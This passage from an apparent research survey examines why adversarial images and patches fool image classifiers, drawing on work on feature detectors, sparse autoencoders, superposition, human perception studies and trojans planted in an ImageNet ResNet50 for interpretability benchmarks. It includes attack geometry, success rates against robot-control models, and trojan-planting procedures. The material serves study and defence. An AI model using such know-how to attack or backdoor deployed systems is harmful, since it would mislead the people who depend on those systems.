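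Some systems can recognise adversarial images from simple statistics, but this does not necessarily reveal the hidden cause. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reduces each image to 51 numbers. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image is from a set of normal ones. A small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial.

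Accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85% when the training and test images came from the same kind of attack. When they came from different attacks, it was usually above 90%, with a low of 86.17%. The most influential measurements included the share of energy in the middle frequencies and the variety of brightness changes.

But FeatureLens doesn't use the network under attack, so it can't show which properties of an image changed that network's output. An attack that adjusts every pixel may leave a recognisable texture across the whole image, even though only a small part of the change affects the output. Yang and colleagues analysed which numbers mattered most to FeatureLens's decisions, but that analysis doesn't explain the network's errors.

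Comparing failed attacks with successful ones would help show whether the traces are related to the error. An experimenter could collect perturbations of the same size from the same method, some that changed the network's answer and some that didn't. If FeatureLens flagged both groups equally often, it would be detecting the method and not the cause of the error. A more direct test would be to edit the attacked images until their 51 numbers looked normal, and then run the network on them again. If it still made the same mistakes, the traces could not have been necessary for them. If the mistakes disappeared, the experimenter would still have to check whether the edit had removed something else that the network was using.

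## Looking inside the network for the cause

Editing the bee patch can show which parts of the picture matter, but not how the network uses them. Suppose the patch stops working whenever someone paints over the balls. The network may have learned to treat balls as evidence for flies, or the balls may trigger the "fly" response by accident, in combination with other visible things. To tell which, an experimenter has to measure the network's internal activations and then change them. Casper and colleagues proposed feature-level adversaries partly as inputs for studying what a network represents.

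### Comparing the patch with a natural object

The comparison uses four versions of each bee photograph: unaltered, with the patch, with a traffic light, and with an unrelated object such as a teapot. The experimenter runs the network on all of them and records the activations in one layer. Subtracting the unaltered photograph's activations from those of each altered version gives the change that each inserted picture causes. If the patch's change has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the traffic light's and 0.3 with the teapot's, the patch affects that layer much as a traffic light does.

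Layers earlier than the one SNAFUE used are more informative, because two images that the network classifies as "fly" for different reasons may have similar activations by the last layer.

A high similarity does not show which property the two pictures share, and single units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use a simple version:

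$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b), \qquad h' = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly that entry is active. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training minimises $\|h - h'\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$, which pushes the sum $h'$ to match the original activations while keeping most of the $z_i$ at zero. Each entry is a candidate for an internal feature, and researchers try to name it by looking at the images that activate it most.

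A feature that seems to mean "round coloured light" can be active for both the patch and the traffic light without affecting the "fly" score. Both pictures contain round coloured things, so the feature would be active even if a hidden texture alone raised the score.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about internal features on a six-level scale. A claim can rank near the top only if someone has changed the feature and measured the effect. They also cite a finding that, on several common tests, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones.

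### Suppressing a feature

To intervene, the experimenter replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h_{new} = h - s\, z_j d_j$$

and lets the rest of the network finish its calculation. A strength of $s = 1$ removes feature $j$ completely. Suppose this cuts the patch's success rate from 80% to 15%, while removing another, equally active feature leaves it at 78%. If the network still recognises ordinary bees and flies, much of the patch's effect must pass through feature $j$. Here too, held-out photographs give the fairest measurement.

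The same suppression should also stop the traffic light from causing the error. If it stops the traffic light but not the patch, the two images cause the error through different mechanisms, even if their activations are similar.

Even when suppression succeeds, the feature's label may still be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "round coloured light" might really respond to a kind of glare. Editing the image as well helps to check the label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines suppression with blurring the image region where a feature is most active, and blurs a random region of the same size for comparison.

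Activation patching, which is unrelated to adversarial patches, copies activations from one run of the network into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers run the network on an input it gets right and on an altered input it gets wrong, copy selected activations from the correct run into the wrong one, and see whether the answer improves. For the bee, the correct run would use the photograph without the patch. Copying in the opposite direction would show whether one feature from the image with the patch is enough to make the network label an ordinary bee a "fly".

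Copying and removing can give different answers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that copying in one component can flip a decision even when removing any single component does not. Suppose "bee" leads by 1 point without the patch, and the patch adds 0.5 points to "fly" through each of four features. "Fly" then leads by 1 point. Removing any one feature still leaves "fly" ahead by 0.5, so an experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

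In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) intervened in this way on two robot-control models. They trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary runs, switched an adversarial patch on and off, and picked the feature whose activity changed most consistently with the patch. They suppressed that feature only when a separate detector flagged the patch. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that each model completed, out of 500 attempts.

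| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 54.4% | 41.4% |
| Patch shown ten times per attempt | 26.0% | 6.2% |
| Same, suppressing the feature when the detector finds the patch | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| No patch, feature suppressed throughout | 35.2% | 19.0% |

The patch lowered π0.5's performance by 28.4 percentage points, and suppressing the feature recovered 6.4 of them. For SmolVLA, suppression recovered 1.4 of the 35.2 points lost, which could be chance. Suppressing the feature exactly when the patch was present brought π0.5 only to 29.2%, so missed detections don't explain the small gain. The last row shows that the models also depend on this feature when there is no patch.

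The feature was therefore a good sign that the patch was present, but it accounted for at most a small part of the patch's damage. Several other features also followed the patch and may account for the rest. Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several entries, in which case removing one entry removes only part of the feature.

### Superposition and interference

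Suppressing features one at a time is especially unreliable when a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, which is known as superposition. A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from a layer of that size, so some of the class directions must overlap.

The overlap causes interference, in which an active feature slightly activates others. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of a target feature $t$ is

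$$r_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(a_t + \sum_{i \ne t} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_t) + b_t\Big)$$

The sum is the interference. It is usually small because few features are active in any one photograph, and a network can learn a negative bias $b_t$ that cancels it.

Suppose a "fly" feature has a bias of −0.5 and overlaps by 0.1 with each of many visible features, such as "red ball", "glossy surface" and "striped cloth". Each active feature has a strength of 1.

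| What the image contains | Sum before the bias | After the bias | Reading of "fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of the visible features | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 12 of the visible features | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A real fly and none of the others | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reading correctly stays at zero with three features, but with twelve it is higher than for a real fly, even though nothing in the image resembles a fly. Training did little to prevent this because ordinary photographs hardly ever contain all twelve features at once.

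Painting over any one object leaves eleven, and the reading falls only to 0.6. It doesn't reach zero until the experimenter has removed seven.

Interference can also explain attacks that nobody can see. If 120 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, activating each at a strength of only 0.1 still adds 1.2 to the target's activation. Interference is therefore consistent with either a visible or a hidden cause.

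### Experiments on small artificial networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks, using a design Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Each network compressed 100 input numbers into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Such a network represents more features when more of its inputs are zero, so the researchers could control superposition by changing the proportion of zeros in the data. They trained 30 networks and attacked each with changes equal to 10% of the size of the input.

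Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features lay in opposite pairs. The researchers then tested the reverse by training networks to resist attacks. These networks represented fewer features, and in the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. However, robust networks were often harder to attack than their superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as the amount.

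In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a toy classifier in which the correct answer is always known. Each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must pass everything through a layer with $m$ dimensions. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer and leaves the correct answer unchanged.

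When there were as many dimensions as classes ($m = k$), every class could have its own direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The accuracy was 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions but 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions, which suggests that the drop comes mainly from crowding, though adding classes could also make the task more fragile by itself.

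The team also derived the best attack from the geometry. To move an input from class $j$ to class $k$, the pixel changes should follow

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where $W_e$ maps the input into the narrow layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Actual attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network this formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the attack follows gradients.

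The results on transfer affect how to interpret the test with retrained copies. When the inputs for different classes were independent, networks trained from different random starts learned different arrangements of features, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data contained strong correlations between classes, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. If the bee patch fools four retrained copies, the cause is not a fault peculiar to one network, but it could still be interference that all five networks share.

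### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The researchers used the overlaps between class directions to predict these side effects for every class except the source and target, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the actual effects. The table shows their results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

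| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is high when the layer is narrow, but the design makes a high correlation likely. In a two-dimensional layer, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so any push from "truck" towards "car" must move the other scores in a fairly predictable way.

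Giving the network ten dimensions instead of two cut the average overlap to a fifth, but the last column shows that the attack still overturned about 85% of its correct answers, compared with 80% for the network with two. Stevinson and colleagues take the uniformly low accuracy under attack as evidence that the vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. The low accuracy also suggests that overlap between classes in the final layer was not the main reason these networks were vulnerable. Interference in earlier layers might have been the main reason, but the experiment didn't measure it.

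Networks can also become crowded without a narrow layer. When the researchers increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis looked at earlier layers by training sparse autoencoders on four stages of ImageNet ResNet18s. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that the robust networks have less superposition, though adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct for another reason.

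They also counted active features. In the last stage, photographs activated 126 features on average, and those altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But a single-step attack activated only 128. The researchers also did not report a count for random noise of the same size, and any unusual image might activate extra features, whether or not they contribute to the error.

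In an exploratory appendix, Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise. They compared 10,000 photographs with successfully attacked versions, using ready-made sparse autoencoders that expand 768 activations of a CLIP vision transformer into 49,152 features. They first checked that the autoencoders preserved the attack. When they replaced the activations in an early or middle layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, at most 2% of the attacked images regained their correct label. In the last layer, 11% regained it, but the replacement also caused 14% of the unaltered photographs to be mislabeled.

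This check matters because an autoencoder that filtered out the attack could not contain the attack's cause. The researchers then compared how many features were active in each kind of image and how much those sets of features overlapped. They did not suppress any features, so the analysis can't show which ones caused the errors.

Bereska and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which more superposition always means more vulnerability. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively carries, and tracked that number as adversarial training became stronger. The number rose to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features, while small ones tended to lose them. In a full-width ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features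 and the deeper ones gained many.

A network can therefore become more robust while storing more features. This agrees with Gorton and Lewis's suspicion that how features are arranged matters. Stevinson and colleagues give a simple example with two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions, so both have the same number of features per dimension. In both networks, classes 1 and 2 are at right angles. In the first, class 3 points halfway between them, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3. In the second, class 3 points halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, and the best attack changes that evidence strongly.

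A direct test would change the superposition in a large trained network and leave everything else alone, but none of these teams could do that. Stevinson and colleagues say their experiments show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. The image experiments also used faint changes across the whole picture, and nobody has shown that a visible patch such as the toaster or bee patch works through interference.

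### A 3 and a 0 that a network reads as a 5

The clearest example of an attack built from visible features comes from *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, in which Wilkinson and Anley of the security company NCC Group trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Its first layer could learn up to 128 features and used nearly 40. The network then split into two branches. One passed the features straight to the final layer. The other compressed them into two numbers, recovered them as well as it could, and passed them to the same final layer. On ordinary digits, the first branch was 95.81% accurate and the second was 94.34% accurate.

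With only two numbers, each feature can be drawn as an arrow in two dimensions. The researchers plotted the arrows and saw that those for the digit 5 lay between those for 3 and 0. They predicted that an image with features of both 3 and 0 would activate the features of 5. One of them then drew a combined 3 and 0 by hand, in pure black and white.

The compressed branch classified the drawing as a 5, while the uncompressed branch favoured 3. Before compression, only one feature of 0 and two of 3 were active. After compression, the features of 5 were also active. Both branches received the same image and features and used the same final layer, so the compression must have produced the 5. If the drawing had looked like a 5, the uncompressed branch should have favoured 5 too. The drawing also had no faint shading that could contain a hidden pattern.

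This demonstration used a deliberately cramped network and has two published images. To see whether larger networks might be vulnerable, Wilkinson and Anley trained toy networks with up to about 1,000 dimensions. The worst overlap for each feature averaged about 0.14 at its lowest, then rose to about 0.21 in the largest networks. They could not explain the rise. The overlap of 0.1 in the "fly" example is therefore not extreme.

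They also examined a published sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, a language model from Google. On average, a feature's closest neighbour overlapped with it by 0.49, and its 27th closest by 0.25. Any four of those 27 neighbours, all fully active, could add up to as much as the feature itself. But some of these features probably overlap because their meanings are related. The researchers did not attack Gemma, and they point out that an attacker would have to identify suitable features and make them active in the same layer. In a language model, the attention mechanism would also have to bring those features together at the same position in the text, and the researchers don't know how to make it do that.

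### Visible features combined for no visible reason

The digit experiment adds a possibility that the original question leaves out. The drawing fools the network through features that people can easily see and name, but describing them as "a 3 and a 0" doesn't explain why the network answers 5. It answers 5 because of where training happened to place three groups of arrows, which has nothing to do with what the digits mean.

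The same could be true of the bee patch. Its colourful balls, the bee's stripes and a few background objects might together activate "fly" through interference. Photographs of similar balls beside a bee could then also fool the network, and painting over enough of the balls would stop the patch from working. Both tests would correctly identify the balls as a cause, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network associates balls with flies.

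Checking the training photographs can help distinguish between these explanations, as it did for the bird feeders and hummingbirds. If few photographs of flies contain round, coloured objects, the network is less likely to have learned to associate the two.

Varying the combination of objects would also help distinguish a learned association from interference. If the network learned an association, one clear example should be enough, and the effect should depend on the kind of object. Interference should instead depend on how many overlapping features are active, and an unrelated object should be able to replace a ball if its direction overlaps with "fly" as much as the ball's does. An experimenter could measure the overlaps, predict which unrelated objects will work, and then paste them in, much as Wilkinson and Anley predicted the 5.

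The repair would also depend on the cause. Training on correctly labelled photographs of bees beside colourful balls could fix the error for that combination whatever the cause. But if the cause is interference, many other combinations could produce the same error, and most of them would never appear in the new photographs.

But overlaps are not always arbitrary. In the vision transformers, networks trained from different random starts developed similar overlaps, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. A feature may overlap with "fly" because both respond to something round and shiny, in which case visual resemblance is part of the explanation.

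### Interference and non-robust features

The theory of non-robust features is mostly about which patterns in the data a network learns, while interference is mostly about how the network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues describe their interference account as complementing the older theory. In their view, the same pattern could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them.

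*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used a toy network with 30 strong input features, which stood for robust features, and 70 weak ones, which stood for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, a network trained normally kept all 100. This shows how adversarial training could reduce superposition by removing non-robust features. But the strong features were 30 times as large, so they counted 900 times as much in the squared error, and it is not surprising that the network dropped the weak ones first.

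The two accounts conflict over whether the patterns in an attack contain any information about the target class. The fixed-label experiment suggests that at least some do, and interference among features unrelated to the target class could not produce that result. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks combine features that are useful on their own. Interference would then be the mechanism, and the older explanation would still mostly hold. They did not test this on mislabelled images.

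Nakkiran's attacks, which fooled one network and almost never transferred to others, may instead exploit overlaps that only that network happens to have. To test this, someone could measure the overlaps in the attacked network and in several retrained copies, then check whether the attacks depend on overlaps that the copies lack.

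## How far people's explanations can be trusted

Most of the tests so far begin with a person who looks at a patch and describes it, for example as "colourful balls". That person can make two mistakes. They can overlook a pattern that people can see, and wrongly conclude that the network was fooled by a hidden one. They can also name something that is in the picture but has no effect on the network. Researchers have studied the first mistake by asking people to choose between a few answers, and the second by planting a known cause in a network and asking people to find it.

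### Faint perturbations that influence people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations made to fool networks also mislead people, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs until ten networks together mistook, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. They changed each colour value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People can notice this change, but with enough time they still see a cat. They also fitted each network with a filter that blurs images roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

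The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped perturbation had the same strength and texture, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

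Participants made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later reported that error rates in this experiment differed by 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants saw an aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups of images, they chose the answer the perturbation was aimed at more than half the time. This result is more informative because damage to the picture alone would not favour "dog" over "cat".

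Perturbations of this size can also hide details that people need. When 50 other people classified the cats and dogs with no time limit, they were wrong 13.5% of the time with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran new experiments with changes of only 2 to 16 brightness steps and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

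| The two versions | Participants | Share of choices that matched the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like for networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 53–55% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with the perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards a different class | 389 | 55–57% |

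The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four strengths, and "cat" stands for several classes. The comparison between two target classes is the best controlled. Participants saw the same pair of omelette pictures whether they were asked which looked more like a cat or which looked more like the other class, and their choices changed with the question. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain that change.

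The effect on people is real but very small. At the faintest strength, people matched the attack in 52% of choices in this comparison, while a network that the attack had not used matched it in 85.3%. One person choosing correctly 52% of the time would need about 2,400 trials to distinguish the result from guessing, since $1.96\sqrt{0.25/2400} \approx 0.02$, so nobody would discover this sensitivity by looking at a few images and reporting what they saw.

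Across images, the human bias also correlated only weakly with that of an unattacked network (between 0.13 and 0.29). People were probably responding in part to the outlines of objects. When Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from two types of network, people found those with more edges more convincing, though the correlation for individual pairs was just 0.16. So a perturbation may contain some structure that influences people and other structure that causes most of the effect on the network.

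### Guessing what the network saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how a network had classified adversarial images that other researchers had made without considering human vision. Some were abstract patterns that a network confidently classified as a bagel or a pinwheel. Some looked like television static. Others were ordinary photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, made using Karmon and colleagues' method.

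In each of their experiments, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this measure reveals little about how often people agreed. In the experiments with 48 images and 48 possible labels, it counted everyone who matched the network at least twice, plus half of those who matched it once. If people chose labels at random, 26.4% would match at least twice and 37.2% exactly once, so $26.4\% + 37.2\%/2 = 45\%$ of them would count as agreeing.

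Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which people gave the network's answer.

| Images and task | Participants | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: network's label or a random one | 185 | 50% | 74.2% |
| Abstract patterns: network's first or second choice | 181 | 50% | 61.6% |
| Abstract patterns: guess the network's label from 48 | 161 | 2.1% | 10.1% |
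| Abstract patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 174 | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 167 | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine options | 164 | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with a small patch: two options | 195 | 50% | 73.5% |
| Objects with an adversarial surface texture: two options | 368 | 50% | 59.6% |

The abstract patterns show why the number of options matters. If people had recognised the network's class in about 48% of the images and guessed the rest, they would have scored 74% with two labels and about 49% with 48 labels. With 48 labels, they scored 10%. So they were mostly ruling out labels that clearly didn't fit, such as "pinwheel" for a round yellow blob, rather than recognising the blob as a bagel.

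Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns. One, which a network classified as a volcano, contains a bright orange curve. When the three wrong options were random, 100 participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the wrong options were objects that share the visible feature, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the volcano pattern, another 100 participants agreed 28.5% of the time. The network chose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels and was more than 99% confident.

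In a further experiment, they made static-like images by taking gradient steps from random noise and asked 200 people to pick which of three images contained a given object. Agreement was at chance overall, and no single image did better. So some adversarial images seem to contain nothing people can use, at least in this kind of test.

The table's row on small patches in photographs is the most relevant to patches. With example pictures of both classes to help them, people chose the right label nearly three-quarters of the time. Karmon and colleagues had already noticed that some of their patches look like miniature versions of the target. However, the wrong label was picked at random, so it is unclear how many participants saw a tiny jaguar and how many saw only that the colours suited a jaguar better than a milk can.

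Zhou and Firestone suspect that people could also decipher the toaster sticker, though they did not test it. They conjecture that if an attack is visible, survives changes of viewpoint, and transfers between accurate networks, its images will tend to resemble the target class. Two findings count against a strong version of this conjecture. Google's peace-sign patch worked without obviously resembling a toaster. And when Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks in the same way, people's agreement with the networks was above chance when the wrong labels were random but below chance when they shared visible features.

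### What "hidden" can mean

These studies set people different tasks, and a pattern that is hidden in one task can be visible in another. The easiest task is to say whether someone has altered the image. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), 330 people judged photographs of birds, some with adversarial perturbations. They mostly missed changes of 1 brightness step but noticed changes of 8 steps more than 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka infer that untrained people could usually identify the cause of a network's failure when the changes are that large. But participants reported only that the image looked altered, not what in the alteration caused the network's answer.

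When choosing between two classes, a person may pick the target class of an adversarial example, such as "cat", slightly more often than chance without being aware of any cat in the picture. Picking the class from a long list is harder, and describing the pattern without a list is harder still.

For the bee patch, people need to be able to describe the feature, because an experimenter can't collect photographs of it or remove it on purpose until someone has said what it is. A pattern that people respond to in 52% of choices but cannot describe is therefore still a hidden motif. But it isn't invisible to people, and it doesn't prove that the network relies on something foreign to human vision. Anyone who claims that a pattern is hidden should report which task people failed, what options they had and how long they looked.

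A strange answer from the network doesn't show that the cause is hidden. Dujmović and colleagues argue that many errors come from features that people can see but ignore. The orange curve is easy to see and describe. People don't call it a volcano because an orange curve could be many things, but the curve is enough for the network to give that label. The curve would therefore be an interpretable feature, though the weight the network gives it is puzzling.

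### Predicting a network from pictures

The other mistake is to name the wrong cause, and synthetic images may make it more likely. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well pictures help people predict what happens inside a network. Participants saw reference pictures that strongly activate one internal feature of InceptionV1. They then chose which of two new photographs would also strongly activate it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

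The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures optimised to activate the feature as much as possible, 92% with ordinary photographs that activate it strongly, and close to the chance level of 50% without any reference pictures. They were also more confident with the photographs than with the synthetic pictures, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

In a second experiment, 23 people again did better with photographs than with synthetic pictures when they had only one reference picture, scoring 73% and 65% respectively. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. Using features that researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret didn't help much either.

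The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the images that participants had to judge were also photographs. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by pairing a test image that activated the feature very strongly with one that activated it very weakly. In ordinary use, where many images fall in between, people would probably do worse with either kind of picture.

People can also do this task accurately without knowing what the feature responds to. Someone who thinks it responds to dogs, when it responds to the fine texture of dog fur, will still choose the right photograph nearly every time.

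### Planting a cause and asking people to find it

Researchers can't mark a person's explanation of an ordinary adversarial patch right or wrong, because nobody knows in advance why the patch fools the network. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 benchmark by planting 12 trojans of three types in an ImageNet ResNet50, so they knew the cause in advance. A trojan is an association between a trigger and a wrong output, deliberately trained into a network.

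| Type | Examples of trigger and wrong answer | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji: "bullfrog"; strawberry beside a red wolf: "goose" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin: "ice cream"; wood grain on a ladle: "capuchin" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork: "cicada"; donut: "spoonbill" | 31–43% |

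To plant a patch or style trojan, the researchers altered and relabelled about one in every 3,000 training images, then trained the network on the full set twice more. For a natural-object trojan, they left the images unaltered and relabelled about one in every 1,500, choosing images in which a detector had found the object, such as a fork. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image. The rest worked only on images from one source class. For example, the colourful balls may work only beside a bee. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

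The researchers then used nine methods to make pictures of what might trigger each wrong answer. One method, TABOR, comes from research on detecting trojans. Four others produce images that strongly activate either the output for the target class or internal neurons that feed into it. The remaining four are pixel-level adversarial patches, feature-level adversaries, a new version of feature-level adversaries that retrains the image generator to produce many patches at once, and SNAFUE, which looks for similar natural photographs. Each method produced 100 pictures per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best.

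A thousand people took part, 100 for each of the nine methods and 100 who saw the pictures from all of them. For each trojan, they used the pictures to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. An extra question with an obvious answer identified people who were not paying attention.

The best single method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time on average. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the eight options, they knew it for about 42% of the questions, since $(0.49 - 0.125)/(1 - 0.125) \approx 0.42$. The strongest methods were the two kinds of feature-level adversary, SNAFUE, and one way of drawing images for the target class. Showing the pictures from all nine methods gave the highest average, but the lead was too small to rule out chance.

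None of the methods succeeded with the style trojans, even though the triggers worked almost every time. This may be partly because most of the tools look for something confined to one part of an image, and partly because a style such as elephant skin is hard to recognise in an abstract picture. People can fail to recognise a very strong and fully visible cause, so their failure to name one is weak evidence that the cause is hidden.

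People sometimes chose the right option for TABOR's pictures, even though the pictures looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. People who have to answer don't guess every option equally often, so a score above 12.5% doesn't prove that they recognised anything.

When the researchers added the four patch triggers to SNAFUE's collection of natural pictures, SNAFUE ranked the real trigger among its top ten in only two of the four cases. In the other two, a person looking at the top ten pictures could not have seen the real trigger.

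### Heat maps that show where but not what

Attribution methods, another common aid, take one image and produce a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on images that already contained a patch trigger, so the correct map was the area of the patch. They measured the correlation between each heat map and that area in a ResNet50 and a VGG19, using 100 images for each method. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines in the picture without using the network.

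Most of the 16 did not clearly beat it. Five did modestly better on average, and only one, occlusion, did so consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the network's output changes. It is similar to the editing tests described earlier, which may be why it did well. It can still fail when the cause is very small, very large, or spread over several places that are each enough on their own.

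Even a perfect heat map would be of limited use for the question about the bee, because the balls and any hidden texture on them occupy the same pixels. A map that lit up exactly over the balls would fit both explanations, but a person would very likely take it to confirm that the balls are the cause.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to improve on these results. One challenge was to beat the 49% with a new method, which Yun and colleagues did by refining the method that retrains an image generator. The other challenge was to identify four natural objects that the organisers had planted as triggers and kept secret. Contestants could use any method.

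| Method | Spoon, gives "lawn mower" | Carrot, gives "drum" | Chair, gives "coho salmon" | Potted plant, gives "punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun's method | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

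Prototype Generation adjusts pixels to activate the target class, with few restrictions on how the result should look. FEUD makes a rough patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and then uses a diffusion model to redraw it as a realistic picture. TextCAVs turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, without needing any pictures, and measures how strongly that direction affects the target class.

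Only TextCAVs and Yun's method found all four trojans. Both compared the network containing the trojans with one that had none. TextCAVs, for example, ranks words by how much more they affect the first network than the second. This helps greatly in finding something planted because it removes the associations that both networks share. Nobody has such a comparison for the bee patch, because no version of the ResNet50 is known to be free of whatever the patch exploits, and a retrained copy might share the flaw.

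SNAFUE's wrong guesses may reflect real associations that the network learned from ordinary photographs. Boxing gloves do go with punching bags, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. These guesses counted as wrong in the contest because they didn't match the planted triggers. Researchers who plant a trigger can be sure of one cause, but planting it doesn't rule out others.

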